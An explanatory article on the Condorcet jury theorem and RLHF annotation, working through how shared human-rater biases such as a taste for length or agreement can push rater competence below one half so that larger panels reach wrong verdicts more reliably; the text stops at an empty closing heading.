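# Shared rater biases and the jury theorem: when adding human raters makes the wrong verdict more certain

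## What does the jury theorem say, and what is a rater's competence?

The Condorcet jury theorem gives conditions under which a larger group voting by majority is more likely than a smaller one to pick the correct one of two options. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher who published the argument in 1785. AI developers now collect similar votes in very large numbers. They show people two responses from a language model (a program that produces text in reply to a prompt), ask which is better, pool the answers and train the model on the result. The theorem is the obvious mathematical reason to expect the pooled answers to be correct, but it assumes that each voter is right more often than wrong.

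### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a prompt asks "Which planet in the solar system has the shortest day?" and gets two responses. One gives Jupiter, which turns once in a little under ten hours. The other gives Mercury and explains that a small planet so close to the Sun naturally spins fast. Jupiter is correct, as Mercury takes about 59 Earth days to turn once. A *rater* is a person who judges such responses, either a paid annotator or a user who votes. An *item* is the prompt with its two responses. The developer receives only the rater's click on one response or the other.

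*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne 2026) describes how developers use raters' clicks. If several raters have judged the same item, the developer combines their votes, for example by majority. The developer then uses the votes to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which response raters would prefer and gives any response a score. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model by reinforcement learning so that it produces high-scoring responses more often. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or *RLHF*.

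Even when only one rater judges each item, training a reward model pools the judgments of many raters. It fits the model to their choices on many similar items, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, so the scores follow whatever the raters tend to favour.

### Condorcet's theorem

*Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) lists the premises in modern form. There are two options, exactly one of which is correct, and each is equally likely to be correct before the vote. The voters choose independently. Each has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, and a simple majority decides. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Condorcet jury theorem* notes that Condorcet also implicitly assumed that a voter errs equally often whichever option is correct. A rater who tends to click the option on the left of the screen would violate that premise.

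For an odd number *n* of voters, the majority is right when at least *m* = (*n* + 1)/2 of them are right. The probability of this is a sum of binomial terms:

$$P_n = \sum_{k=m}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability of exactly *k* correct votes. The factor $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the chance that one particular set of *k* voters is right and everyone else is wrong, and the binomial coefficient counts the sets of that size. Condorcet showed that if *p* is above one half, $P_n$ rises as *n* increases through the odd numbers, and tends to 1.

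If each voter is right 60 percent of the time (*p* = 0.6), a majority vote among three voters is right 64.8 percent of the time, among five about 68 percent, among eleven about 75 percent and among 101 about 98 percent. If *p* is 0.8 instead, thirteen voters are enough to pass 99 percent, as Grofman and colleagues point out.

Why does accuracy rise at every step? Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof. Add two voters to a group of *n*. They can change the verdict only if the group was split by a single vote. Either the majority was wrong by one vote and both newcomers are right, or it was right by one vote and both newcomers are wrong. Subtracting the probability of the harmful change from that of the helpful one leaves

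$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{n}{m}\,\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]^{m}\,(2p-1)$$

For any *p* strictly between 0 and 1, the first two factors are positive, so the product has the same sign as 2*p* − 1. That is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below, a case covered in the next section. At *p* = 0.6, going from one voter to three raises the probability of a correct majority by 4.8 percentage points, and going from three to five raises it by about 3.5.

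The limit follows from the law of large numbers, by which the share of correct votes settles at *p* as the number of independent voters grows. The share's typical distance from *p* is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For *p* = 0.6, that is about 5 percentage points with 100 voters and 1.5 points with 1,000, so the share rarely falls below 50 percent. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, remarks that mathematicians already knew this law in 1785, and that Condorcet added the result that the majority's chance of being correct rises steadily as a finite group grows.

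Few specialists now take the limit literally. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann say that the conclusion that huge groups are infallible is false in almost all real applications. They defend only the claim that larger groups are more reliable, which they base on weaker premises than Condorcet's. Condorcet himself put less weight on group size than the theorem's reputation suggests. According to Urken, in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, he repeatedly ranked the competence of the voters above every other structural feature of a voting process.

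### A fair procedure or a way to find the answer

One can defend majority voting without reference to truth. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) presents the standard argument, a theorem Kenneth May proved in 1952. With two options and an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only rule that always yields a single winner, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and never makes a winning option lose because a voter switched to it. This holds even if the voters know nothing about the question, so the theorem makes majority rule attractive as a way to settle a disagreement but gives no reason to believe the result is correct.

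On Condorcet's premises, each vote for a response multiplies the odds that it is correct by *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that a rater is correct. With *p* = 0.6, that factor is 1.5. Opposing votes cancel, so only the margin matters. If ten raters split six to four, the odds in favour of the majority's response are 1.5², or 2.25 to 1. If a hundred raters split sixty to forty, the odds are 1.5²⁰, or roughly 3,300 to 1. Anyone who accepts the premises should treat that second result as close to proof, even though most people would see it as a sign of disagreement, so the premises need careful examination.

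Not all developers rely on this argument. Coyne distinguishes several roles for raters. They can extend a developer's own judgment to more cases than its staff could read. Coyne finds this role in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained by RLHF, whose researchers selected raters partly for agreement with themselves. Raters can also have the authority to decide how a system behaves, as a representative sample of the public. Or they can supply evidence about some fact. Coyne places Anthropic's early RLHF work here, and quotes its researchers' hope that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would do about as well as a smaller set with more checking. Coyne thinks Condorcet-style reasoning can justify reducing many votes to one verdict when they concern objective facts. The jury theorem is relevant to RLHF to the extent that developers treat ratings as evidence of this kind.

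### Competence, noise and shared bias

A rater's *competence* is the probability that the rater picks the correct response on a given item or kind of item. No rater has the same competence on everything. Suppose a rater is right 90 percent of the time on four fifths of the items and 30 percent of the time on the remaining fifth. The average over items is 78 percent, which hides the rater's poor performance on that last fifth. Condorcet's formula therefore has to use the rater's competence on the item being voted on. Unless otherwise qualified, *average competence* here means competence averaged over raters on one item, not over items. If a developer draws raters at random from a large pool, the average competence on an item is the share of the pool that would pick the correct response.

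In the planets example, suppose first that twenty of a hundred raters know the answer is Jupiter, and the other eighty guess between Jupiter and Mercury as if by tossing a coin. About forty of the guessers choose each planet, so Jupiter wins by about sixty votes to forty. Average competence is 0.6, although four raters in five have no idea of the answer. The guessers will rarely split exactly evenly. The number choosing Jupiter typically differs from half by four or five when there are eighty guessers, and by about fourteen when there are eight hundred. This difference grows far more slowly than the number of guessers, so it matters less as the crowd gets larger. Errors like these, which scatter in both directions and cancel in a large pool, are *noise*.

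Now suppose that the eighty read the explanation in the second response instead of tossing coins. Many find it plausible that a small planet near the Sun should spin fast, and 70 percent of them choose Mercury. Of the hundred raters, 56 then choose Mercury and 44 choose Jupiter, of whom 20 know the answer and 24 guess it. With a thousand raters, the expected count is 560 for Mercury and 440 for Jupiter. Hiring more raters doesn't change the 70 percent, because every new rater who does not know the answer has the same inclination. This is *shared bias*, a tendency common to raters that pushes their errors in the same direction.

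A shared bias does not always make the majority wrong. If only 55 percent of the uninformed raters had leaned towards Mercury, Jupiter would still have won by about 56 to 44. With a fifth of the raters informed, the majority becomes wrong when more than five in eight of the rest lean the wrong way. But even a 55 percent lean lowers average competence from 0.60 to 0.56, and adding raters does not restore it. Nor does adding raters remove a shared bias from ratings on a numerical scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats the averaging of many estimates as a jury theorem in its own right, in which the average converges on the true value only if the estimates are correct in expectation, that is, if they have no common slant.

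Raters who never talk to each other can still violate Condorcet's independence premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes that make votes go right or wrong together, including shared evidence, a shared language, shared concepts and even the heat in the room. In the planet example, the common cause is the explanation that all the raters read. Across many items, only some of which have a tempting wrong explanation, the raters' errors correlate, because one rater's mistake is a sign that the item has such an explanation. On this one item, with raters drawn at random from the pool, the votes are independent, and each has a probability of 0.44 of being right. The same bias therefore appears as correlated errors across items and as reduced average competence on a single item. The second description is usually more convenient for working out how a larger pool affects a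 given verdict.

Agreement between raters isn't a reliable measure of their competence either. Grofman and colleagues report Feld's result that a true-false exam can be marked without an answer key. If the theorem's premises hold, apart from equal competence, one can estimate how good each person is from how often that person sides with the majority. This works as long as majorities are mostly right. Among the hundred raters above, the 56 who side with the majority are the ones who got it wrong, so a developer who used agreement as a quality check would mark down the twenty who knew the answer.

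### What "wrong" requires

To say that 56 raters out of a hundred are wrong, one needs a standard of correctness that does not come from the vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fact that makes an option correct must not depend on who votes, how they deliberate or how their votes are counted. The length of Jupiter's day meets this condition. If "better response" just meant "the response that most people in the pool would pick", the pool as a whole could never be wrong, and Mercury would be the better response. Condorcet's theorem would then reduce to the obvious point that large samples are better than small ones at showing what the majority thinks.

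Whether a developer has asked raters for preferences or judgments depends partly on the wording of the question. Dietrich and Spiekermann use Britain's referendum on the European Union as an example. Asking voters whether they "prefer" to remain collects preferences, while asking whether membership is "better for the UK" at least raises a question that could have a true answer. Coyne similarly observes that raters who are asked only which output they prefer are not necessarily giving evidence about anything.

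The main claims below therefore concern items with a checkable answer, such as a sum, a date, whether a program passes its tests, or whether a summary matches its source. For these items, someone can find out which response is correct, or more correct, without consulting the raters, and can then compare the raters' verdicts with that answer.

The theorem does not apply to matters of taste. If raters split 60–40 over two birthday poems, the minority has made no mistake, and the split itself is the information worth keeping. Contested moral and political questions are harder to place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem does not need a grand theory of objective moral truth, and a standard that a society had settled on before the vote would be enough. But these questions lack an answer key that people on both sides would accept, and without one nobody can tell whether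 raters' competence on such an item is above or below one half.

In many real items, neither response is better in every way. The correct response may be curt and the incorrect one patient and clear, and a rater who has to name the better response overall may choose the second while knowing that it contains an error. The reward model receives only that choice, so competence, as defined here, depends on which response the rater picks, not on what the rater believes.

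## What happens to a majority whose members are more often wrong than right?

Condorcet's formula applies to any value of *p*, and the familiar result reverses when *p* is below one half. The majority is then less reliable than a single rater, and it gets worse as the panel grows. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, call this the "sting" in the theorem's tail.

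### The mirror image

Suppose an odd number *n* of raters vote independently on one item. Write $P_n(p)$ for the probability that the majority is right when each rater is right with probability *p*. An odd panel cannot tie, so the majority is wrong exactly when more than half of the raters are wrong. Each of them is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Counting wrong votes in this panel is therefore the same calculation as counting right votes in a panel whose members are right with probability 1 − *p*, which gives

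$$1 - P_n(p) = P_n(1-p)$$

A panel of raters with a competence of 0.45 reaches the wrong verdict exactly as often as an equally large panel with a competence of 0.55 reaches the right one. As the panels grow, the chance that the 0.55 panel is right rises towards 1, so the chance that the 0.45 panel is right falls towards 0. *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) includes this fall in its statement of Condorcet's result. If competence is exactly one half, the majority is right half the time, whatever the panel's size.

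When each rater is right with probability *p* = 0.45, going from one rater to three lowers accuracy from 45 percent to 42.5 percent. Accuracy falls because the two added raters overturn a correct first verdict in 13.6 percent of all cases and a wrong one in only 11.1 percent.

| Raters | Majority right, *p* = 0.45 | Hoeffding's ceiling, *p* = 0.45 | Majority right, *p* = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 99.5% | 40.0% |
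| 3 | 42.5% | 98.5% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 40.7% | 97.5% | 31.7% |
| 25 | 30.6% | 88.2% | 15.4% |
| 101 | about 16% | 60.4% | about 2% |
| 1,001 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

In the planet example, where average competence was 0.44, a majority of 101 raters would pick Jupiter only about 11 percent of the time.

The ceiling in the third column comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of many independent votes is likely to stray from its expected value. The majority can be right only if the share of correct votes exceeds its expected value *p* by at least ½ − *p*. For *p* below one half, as Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, shows, it follows that

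$$P_n(p) \le \exp\!\left(-2n\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p\right)^2\right)$$

The ceiling on the majority's chance of being right falls exponentially as raters are added. If each rater is right with probability 0.45, the ceiling halves with every 139 extra raters, and at 0.40 it halves with every 35. The exponent is also proportional to the square of the distance between that probability and one half, so when the distance is halved, a panel must be four times as large to reach the same ceiling. Getting the ceiling below 1 percent takes about 230 raters at 0.40, about 920 at 0.45 and about 23,000 at 0.49.

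The bound is loose, as the table shows, and close to useless for small panels, but it gets the broad pattern right. If each rater has a 0.45 chance of being right, the majority verdict of a panel of five is only about four percentage points less likely to be right than one person's answer. With a thousand such raters, the majority is almost certain to be wrong.

### Raters of unequal competence

Real raters differ in competence, but Owen and colleagues proved that this hardly matters for very large groups. If the votes are independent, the majority's accuracy tends to 1 when average competence stays above one half by some fixed amount, and to 0 when it stays below one half by some fixed amount. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different*, also credit the above-one-half case to Boland, who published in the same year as Owen and colleagues. Hoeffding's inequality gives a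 quick proof of both cases because it doesn't require every vote to have the same probability of being correct. The ceiling above still holds with average competence in place of *p*.

The raters' average chance of being correct may move towards one half as the number of raters, *n*, grows. Arrhenius and Markström report that the majority's accuracy still tends to 1 if the average is above one half and the gap shrinks more slowly than 1/√*n*. By symmetry, accuracy tends to 0 if the average is below one half and the gap shrinks that slowly. This happens because random variation in the share of correct votes shrinks at the rate 1/√*n*, so a gap that shrinks more slowly eventually becomes much larger than the variation.

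In a small group, the majority can be right more than half the time even when average competence is below one half. For example, three raters with competences of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.05 have an average competence of 0.483. The two stronger raters are both right 49 percent of the time. In another 2.1 percent of cases, only one of them is right but the third rater is right too, so the majority is right 51.1 percent of the time. If all three raters had a competence of 0.483, the majority would be right only 47.5 percent of the time. The unequal group does better because the weak rater lowers the average a lot but can cast only one wrong vote.

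The exception disappears if this panel is enlarged in the same proportions. With 66 raters at 0.7 and 33 at 0.05, the majority is right about a third of the time, and this falls to about 9 percent with 999 raters in the same mix.

Owen and colleagues calculated when the raters' average accuracy determines whether the majority is right more than half the time. With three raters, the majority cannot be right that often unless the average exceeds 0.471, and it must be once the average exceeds 0.529. The lower limit rises to about 0.486 for eleven raters and 0.498 for 101, so the range of averages that leave the answer uncertain shrinks quickly. Only an average of exactly one half leaves it uncertain for panels of every size. A large panel's accuracy can then be anywhere from 39 to 61 percent, depending on how competence is spread among its members.

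Mixing strong and weak raters does not reliably help when their average competence is above one half. Arrhenius and Markström state that such a panel is at least as accurate as one whose members all have that average competence. But Owen and colleagues give a counterexample with three voters, one who is always right and two who are each right 28 percent of the time. Their average competence is 52 percent, yet their majority is right only 48 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for three voters who are each right 52 percent of the time.

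These exceptions concern panels whose members are fixed in advance. Suppose instead that a developer draws three raters at random from a large pool, of whom two thirds have a competence of 0.7 and one third 0.05. Each vote is then independent and has a 0.483 chance of being right. The chance of a correct verdict is 47.5 percent, the same as if every rater had a competence of 0.483, and it keeps falling as the developer draws more raters. For a large labelling operation that assigns raters at random, the share of the pool that would pick the correct response is what matters, even in small panels.

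### Adding raters to an existing panel

With a fixed panel, it is harder to tell whether a particular newcomer will help. In *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, Feld and Grofman (1984) examined six plausible rules, such as "someone better than the group's average will improve it", and found a counterexample to each. They assume that an evenly split group is right half the time.

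The effect is simplest when the existing group has an even number of members. A newcomer's vote then matters only if the others tie, in which case it replaces the coin flip that would have broken the tie. So a newcomer raises the group's accuracy if their competence is above one half and lowers it if below, however they compare with the rest. For example, when a rater with a competence of 0.45 joins four raters who each have a competence of 0.30, the panel's accuracy drops from 21.6 percent to 20.3 percent, even though the newcomer is much more competent than the others.

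When a group has an odd number of members, adding someone whose competence is well above one half can still make its majority less accurate. Feld and Grofman give the example of a group with competences of 0, 0.8 and 0.8, whose majority is right 64 percent of the time. Adding a member with a competence of 0.65 lowers this to 63.2 percent. They also show that if everyone, including the newcomer, is at or above one half, a newcomer who is more likely to be right than the group's majority always improves it. Swapping right and wrong shows that if everyone is at or below one half, a newcomer who is less likely to be right than the majority always makes it worse.

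In their most striking example, a group of three has competences of 0, 0.76 and 0.76. The average is just above one half, and the majority is right 57.8 percent of the time. Doubling the group in the same proportions reduces this to 54.4 percent, and a group of thirty still reaches only 55.7 percent. Accuracy must eventually approach 1, but only in a much larger group. With competences of 1, 0.24 and 0.24 instead, doubling the group raises accuracy from 42.2 percent to 45.6 percent, although average competence is below one half and a large enough group in this mix will almost always be wrong. If adding a few raters seemed to help in a small pilot, that would therefore be weak evidence about how a few thousand would perform.

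### More likely to be wrong, and more convincing

A larger panel can make a wrong verdict "more certain" in two senses. The first, discussed so far, is that the panel becomes more likely to reach the wrong verdict. The second is that someone who sees the votes and has to decide how much to trust them becomes more confident as the panel grows, and their confidence rises just as fast when the majority is wrong.

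Suppose 25 raters split 15 to 10, and an observer has no prior reason to favour either response. As noted earlier, each vote of margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by *p*/(1 − *p*), a rule that List (2002) derives from Bayes's theorem in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*. If the observer assumes that *p* is 0.6, the five-vote margin gives odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is an 88 percent chance that the majority is right. If *p* is really 0.4, that chance is only 12 percent.

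The split doesn't show whether the raters are more often right or wrong. Fifteen to ten is the expected result for 25 raters whether each is right 60 percent or 40 percent of the time, and a split of that size, in one direction or the other, occurs about 18 percent of the time in both cases. Goodin and Estlund make the general point with a large electorate that votes 60 to 40. If voters are independent and equally competent, their competence must be close to 0.60 or close to 0.40, and the count alone doesn't show which. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, note that someone who sees only the verdicts cannot tell even a unanimously wrong panel from a unanimously right one.

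A more careful observer would allow for both possibilities. Suppose she thinks it 90 percent likely that competence on this item is 0.6 and 10 percent likely that it is 0.4. After a 15–10 split, she should give the majority an 81 percent chance of being right. After a 60–40 split, she should give it about 90 percent, and a larger panel cannot raise that further. More votes let her estimate more precisely how strongly raters lean, but they don't reduce her original doubt about whether raters lean toward the right answer. The naive observer, who is sure that competence is 0.6, would be more than 99.9 percent confident after the same 60–40 split.

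A large majority can be a reason for suspicion. Goodin and Estlund cite the United States Senate's vote for the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorised force in Vietnam and passed by 88 votes to 2, a majority of about 98 percent. They find it hard to believe that senators were either 98 percent or only 2 percent reliable on the question, and think it more likely that the senators all relied on the same biased source, President Johnson's account. Grofman and colleagues give an artificial example with three voters, two of whom have a competence of 0.8 while the third is always wrong. A two-to-one majority of these voters is right two times in three, but a unanimous vote is always wrong.

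If an observer knew that competence on an item was 0.4, she could take the minority's response, and the votes would be as useful as votes at 0.6. Similarly, Aksu points out that swapping the verdicts of a checker that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones makes it useful. Votes carry no information only when competence is exactly 0.5. When competence is below 0.5, the difficulty is knowing that it is.

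### What the reversal needs

The calculations above assume that raters vote independently once the item is fixed. This allows a shared bias that lowers *p* for all of them, but it rules out copying. Copying slows the reversal. In the extreme case, where everyone follows one rater with a competence of 0.45, a panel of any size is right 45 percent of the time. Arrhenius and Markström give a bound, due to Ladha, that allows for correlated votes. With right and wrong swapped, it guarantees that a majority of 1,001 independent raters at 0.45 is wrong at least 91 percent of the time. If the votes have an average correlation of just 0.01, the guarantee drops to about 48 percent. The true figure may be higher, but near-certain error is no longer assured.

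The margin rule also depends, as List stresses, on Condorcet's premise that raters err equally often whichever response is correct. Suppose instead that they choose the left-hand response 70 percent of the time when it is correct and 55 percent of the time when it is not. If 60 of 100 raters choose the left-hand response, it has a clear majority, but 60 is closer to the 55 expected if the right-hand response is correct than to the 70 expected if the left-hand one is. With even prior odds, Bayes's theorem gives the right-hand response an 85 percent chance of being correct.

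Finally, all the votes must concern the same item. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that votes are plausibly independent only after one holds fixed everything that influences them in common, such as the evidence and how it is presented. It adds that holding more of these influences fixed makes it more likely that some of the resulting cases are misleading ones, where people do worse than chance.

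## How can a taste for style or agreement push raters below one half?

A rater who knows nothing about a question and tosses a coin is right half the time, so ignorance alone cannot take competence below one half. Something has to draw raters towards the wrong response. This can be a *surface feature*, a property that can vary without any change in correctness, such as length, formatting, a confident tone or agreement with the reader. Raters who like such a feature can fall below one half even if they have some ability to tell right from wrong.

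### Truth against a surface feature

Suppose the wrong response to some item is the longer one. Let *t* stand for the pull of whatever signs of truth the rater can detect, and *b* for the pull of the extra length. In a simple model, the difference between the two is the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that the rater picks the correct response:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = t - b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-b)}}$$

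This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the difference between two scores split into a part due to truth, *t*, and an opposing part due to the surface feature, *b*. Competence *p* is one half when *t* and *b* are equal, and below one half exactly when *b* exceeds *t*.

With *t* = 1 and two responses of equal length, the odds of a correct choice are *e* to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, so the rater is right 73 percent of the time. If the wrong response is longer and *b* = 1.5, the odds are divided by about 4.5, which leaves 0.61 to 1, and the rater is right only 38 percent of the time. The rater is no worse at detecting the truth, since *t* is still 1, but a majority of 101 such raters would be right less than 1 percent of the time.

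A much weaker taste is enough to push raters below one half when the truth is hard to see. With *b* = 0.3, a rater is still right 90 percent of the time on an item where *t* = 2.5, such as a sum that anyone can check. On an item where *t* is only 0.1, the same taste lowers the rater's accuracy from 52 percent to 45 percent. A developer who tested raters on easy items would therefore hardly notice a bias that makes them wrong more often than right on hard ones.

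The condition that *b* exceeds *t* applies to each rater separately, so a pool's average competence can fall below one half even when its average *t* exceeds its average *b*. In the planet example, the eighty uninformed raters couldn't detect the truth, so their *t* was 0, and 70 percent of them chose Mercury, which corresponds to *b* = 0.85. If the twenty informed raters have the same *b* and a *t* of 10, they are practically certain to choose Jupiter. The average *t* in the pool is then 2, more than twice *b*, yet average competence is still 0.44. Knowledge concentrated in a few raters raises the average *t* a great deal, but each of those raters still has only one vote.

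Analyses of human votes on model responses use formulas of the same form. LMSYS (2024), which started the public voting site Chatbot Arena, added differences in length, headers and lists to a Bradley-Terry regression. *MedArena* (2026) models clinicians' choices as a logistic function of the difference in skill between two models plus a weighted sum of style differences, including whether a response has citations. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the coefficient on length was 0.17 in the first of two stages of voting, with an interval that includes zero, and 0.39 in the second. Chatbot Arena published a length coefficient of 0.25 in 2024.

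These coefficients depend on how each study scales a difference in length, so they suggest only a rough size for *b*, not its value for a particular pair of responses. On the log-odds scale, pulls between 0.17 and 0.39 would turn an even choice into one of 54 to 60 percent for the longer response. Pulls of that size could reverse a verdict only where *t* is small, and the regressions do not measure *t* because they have no answer key. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a French voting site, warns that the preference for a model that remains after adjusting for presentation "should not be read as pure skill". It can include a taste for any unmeasured feature.

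### When raters like to be agreed with

Extra length draws every rater who likes length towards the same response, whereas a taste for agreement draws each rater towards the response that matches their own opinion. If *t* = 1 and *b* = 1.5, as before, and one response endorses a common misconception, raters who hold the misconception are right 38 percent of the time. For raters who hold the true belief, both pulls favour the correct response, so the log-odds are 2.5 and they are right 92 percent of the time.

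If half the pool holds the misconception, average competence is 65 percent and the majority verdict of a large pool will be right. Average competence falls below one half only if more than about 78 percent of the raters hold the misconception. A taste for agreement is therefore a shared bias to the extent that raters share the error, so varied opinions in the pool offer some protection against it, but not against a taste for length.

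That protection is weaker when users vote on replies to their own prompts, because the raters are then the people who asked the question. Most people who ask why Mercury spins so fast already believe that it does, so this misconception may be nearly universal among the raters even if most other people don't share it.

### The same taste can help

If the longer response is the correct one, a bias toward length makes raters more accurate. A rater with *t* = 1 and *b* = 1.5 is then right 92 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent without the bias. Arena, which now runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, similarly cautions in its analysis of emotional tone that a positive tone may go with better answers, so a preference for it may partly be a preference for quality. A bias therefore doesn't in itself make a rater incompetent, because its effect on an item depends on which response has the favored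 feature.

Suppose the longer response is correct on 80 percent of items. A single rater with this taste is then right 81 percent of the time on average, compared with 73 percent for a rater without it. The taste improves a single rater's average accuracy whenever the longer response is correct on more than about 65 percent of items.

A very large panel does worse with the taste than without it. Without it, every rater has a competence of 73 percent on every item, and the majority is almost always right. With it, the majority is almost always right on four fifths of the items and almost always wrong on the rest, so its accuracy is 80 percent. A habit that makes each rater more accurate overall can therefore make the panel less accurate, because the panel didn't need help on the easy items and can't correct the errors the habit causes on the others. We call an item *misleading* if average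 competence on it is below one half.

### Independence or competence, but rarely both

Condorcet's premises of independence and competence are hard to satisfy together when items differ in this way. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) argue this with the example of a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The economists do not talk to each other, but they all read the same figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same theories. The shared figures and theories are common causes of the kind described earlier, so the economists tend to be wrong together.

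The remedy, based on a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to hold the common causes fixed. For Dietrich and Spiekermann, these include the correct answer and everything else that influences more than one voter. Only private influences still vary, such as a quarrel at home that clouds one adviser's judgment. For raters, the causes to hold fixed would be the prompt, both responses, the instructions and the screen layout.

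Roughly sorting items by difficulty is not enough to predict how often a majority will be right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested panels of nine AI judges, which are language models used as raters. Their majority was right 72 percent of the time, while Condorcet's formula predicted about 94 percent, even after allowing for differences in difficulty between items. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8 percent of the gap. Sorting items into ten levels of difficulty explained more, but left 66 to 87 percent of the gap unexplained, depending on the dataset. Equally hard items can still mislead the judges in different ways.

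Holding the common causes fixed makes independence plausible, but it changes what competence has to mean. Economists may well be right more often than wrong over all questions about recessions, yet few were right about this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence, because independence is plausible only if one holds many facts fixed, and competence on every resulting kind of case is plausible only if one holds few. In their later handbook chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer in a security video. Jurors in that case will mostly be right only when they are not paying attention to the evidence. Likewise, someone who clicks at random would be a better rater than those who are right 38 percent of the time.

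Dietrich and Spiekermann show that even when raters are independent on each item, it is not enough for them to be competent on average over items. In their example, half of all problems are easy, with a competence of 0.99, and half are difficult, with a competence of 0.49. A single voter is right 74 percent of the time. A huge group is right on the easy half and wrong on the difficult half, so its accuracy is only 50 percent, even though each voter does barely worse than a coin toss on the difficult problems.

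### The Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem

Dietrich and Spiekermann require only a *tendency to competence*, which is weaker than competence on every problem. Competence must be above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. For example, it must be 0.7 on at least as many items as it is 0.3. All voters must also have the same competence on each item. Drawing raters at random from a large pool meets this condition.

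If votes are independent once the problem is fixed, and competence has this tendency, two conclusions follow. A larger (odd) panel is never less accurate, averaged over items, than a smaller one. And as the panel grows, its accuracy approaches

$$\Pr\!\left(p > \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12 \Pr\!\left(p = \tfrac12\right)$$

where *p* is competence on a randomly chosen item. In words, the limit is the share of items that are not misleading, with neutral items (those on which competence is exactly one half) counted half. The Stanford Encyclopedia names the result the Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem. Condorcet's limit of 1 returns only if competence is above one half on every item.

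The limit follows from how a very large panel votes on each kind of item. To show the first conclusion, we can use an observation from *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026), a mathematical study of majority votes over mixtures of items. If one item has a competence of 0.35 and another has 0.65, a larger panel gains as much accuracy on the second as it loses on the first, so their average accuracy is exactly one half at every panel size. Under tendency to competence, we can pair every misleading item with one whose competence is equally far above one half. The remaining items are neutral or have a competence above one half, so a larger panel can only help.

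The result offers no protection on the misleading items themselves. The average rises only because the other items gain more than these lose.

### Two mixtures

In the first mixture, competence is 0.65 on 80 percent of items and 0.35 on the other 20 percent, so a single rater is right on 59 percent of items. This mixture meets the premise because 0.65 and 0.35 are equally far from one half and the higher value is four times as common. In the second mixture, competence is 0.45 on 60 percent of items and 0.9 on the other 40 percent. A single rater does slightly better here, at 63 percent, but the mixture fails the premise because no items have a competence of 0.55 to balance those at 0.45.

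| Raters per item | First mixture, all items | First mixture, misleading fifth | Second mixture, all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 35.0% | 63.0% |
| 3 | 63.1% | 28.2% | 64.4% |
| 5 | 65.9% | 23.5% | 64.1% |
| 9 | 69.7% | 17.2% | 62.7% |
| 25 | 76.4% | 6.0% | 58.4% |
| 101 | 79.9% | 0.1% | about 49% |
| Limit | 80% | 0% | 40% |

In the first mixture, pooling raises average accuracy but also changes which items get wrong verdicts. A single rater errs on 41 items in a hundred, of which 28 are ordinary items where the errors are noise and 13 are misleading. A huge panel errs on only 20, all of them misleading. The developer has about half as many wrong labels, but they all favour whatever misled the raters.

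Raters who cannot detect the truth at all (*t* = 0) can produce exactly this mixture. If every rater prefers the longer response with a pull of 0.62, and the longer response is correct on 80 percent of items, competence is 0.65 on those items and 0.35 on the rest. A very large panel of these raters reaches 80 percent accuracy by identifying the longer response, which a program could do by counting words.

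The second mixture is the dangerous one because adding raters helps at first. Three raters do better than one, so a developer who stopped there would have reason to hire more. But five do slightly worse than three, nine do worse than one, and the majority of 101 raters is right only about half the time. As more raters are added, the majority's accuracy approaches 40 percent, the share of items where competence is 0.9.

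This happens because accuracy levels off after a few raters on items where competence is far from one half. At a competence of 0.9, three raters already reach 97 percent accuracy, so more raters can add little. At 0.45, each extra pair of raters lowers accuracy only slightly, but accuracy keeps falling through hundreds of raters. Going from one rater to three raises overall accuracy by 2.9 percentage points through the easy items and lowers it by 1.5 through the misleading ones. Going from three to five raises it by 0.8 points and lowers it by 1.1.

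The weak taste from earlier, *b* = 0.3, is enough to produce the second mixture. It gives a competence of 0.9 where *t* = 2.5 and 0.45 where *t* = 0.1, so the mixture results if 40 percent of items are of the first kind, 60 percent are of the second, and the wrong response always has the feature. That last assumption is a strong one. If the correct response has the feature on half of the hard items, competence on those items rises to 0.60 and the limit rises from 40 percent to 70 percent, slightly above the 67 percent of a single rater.

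### What an average over items can guarantee

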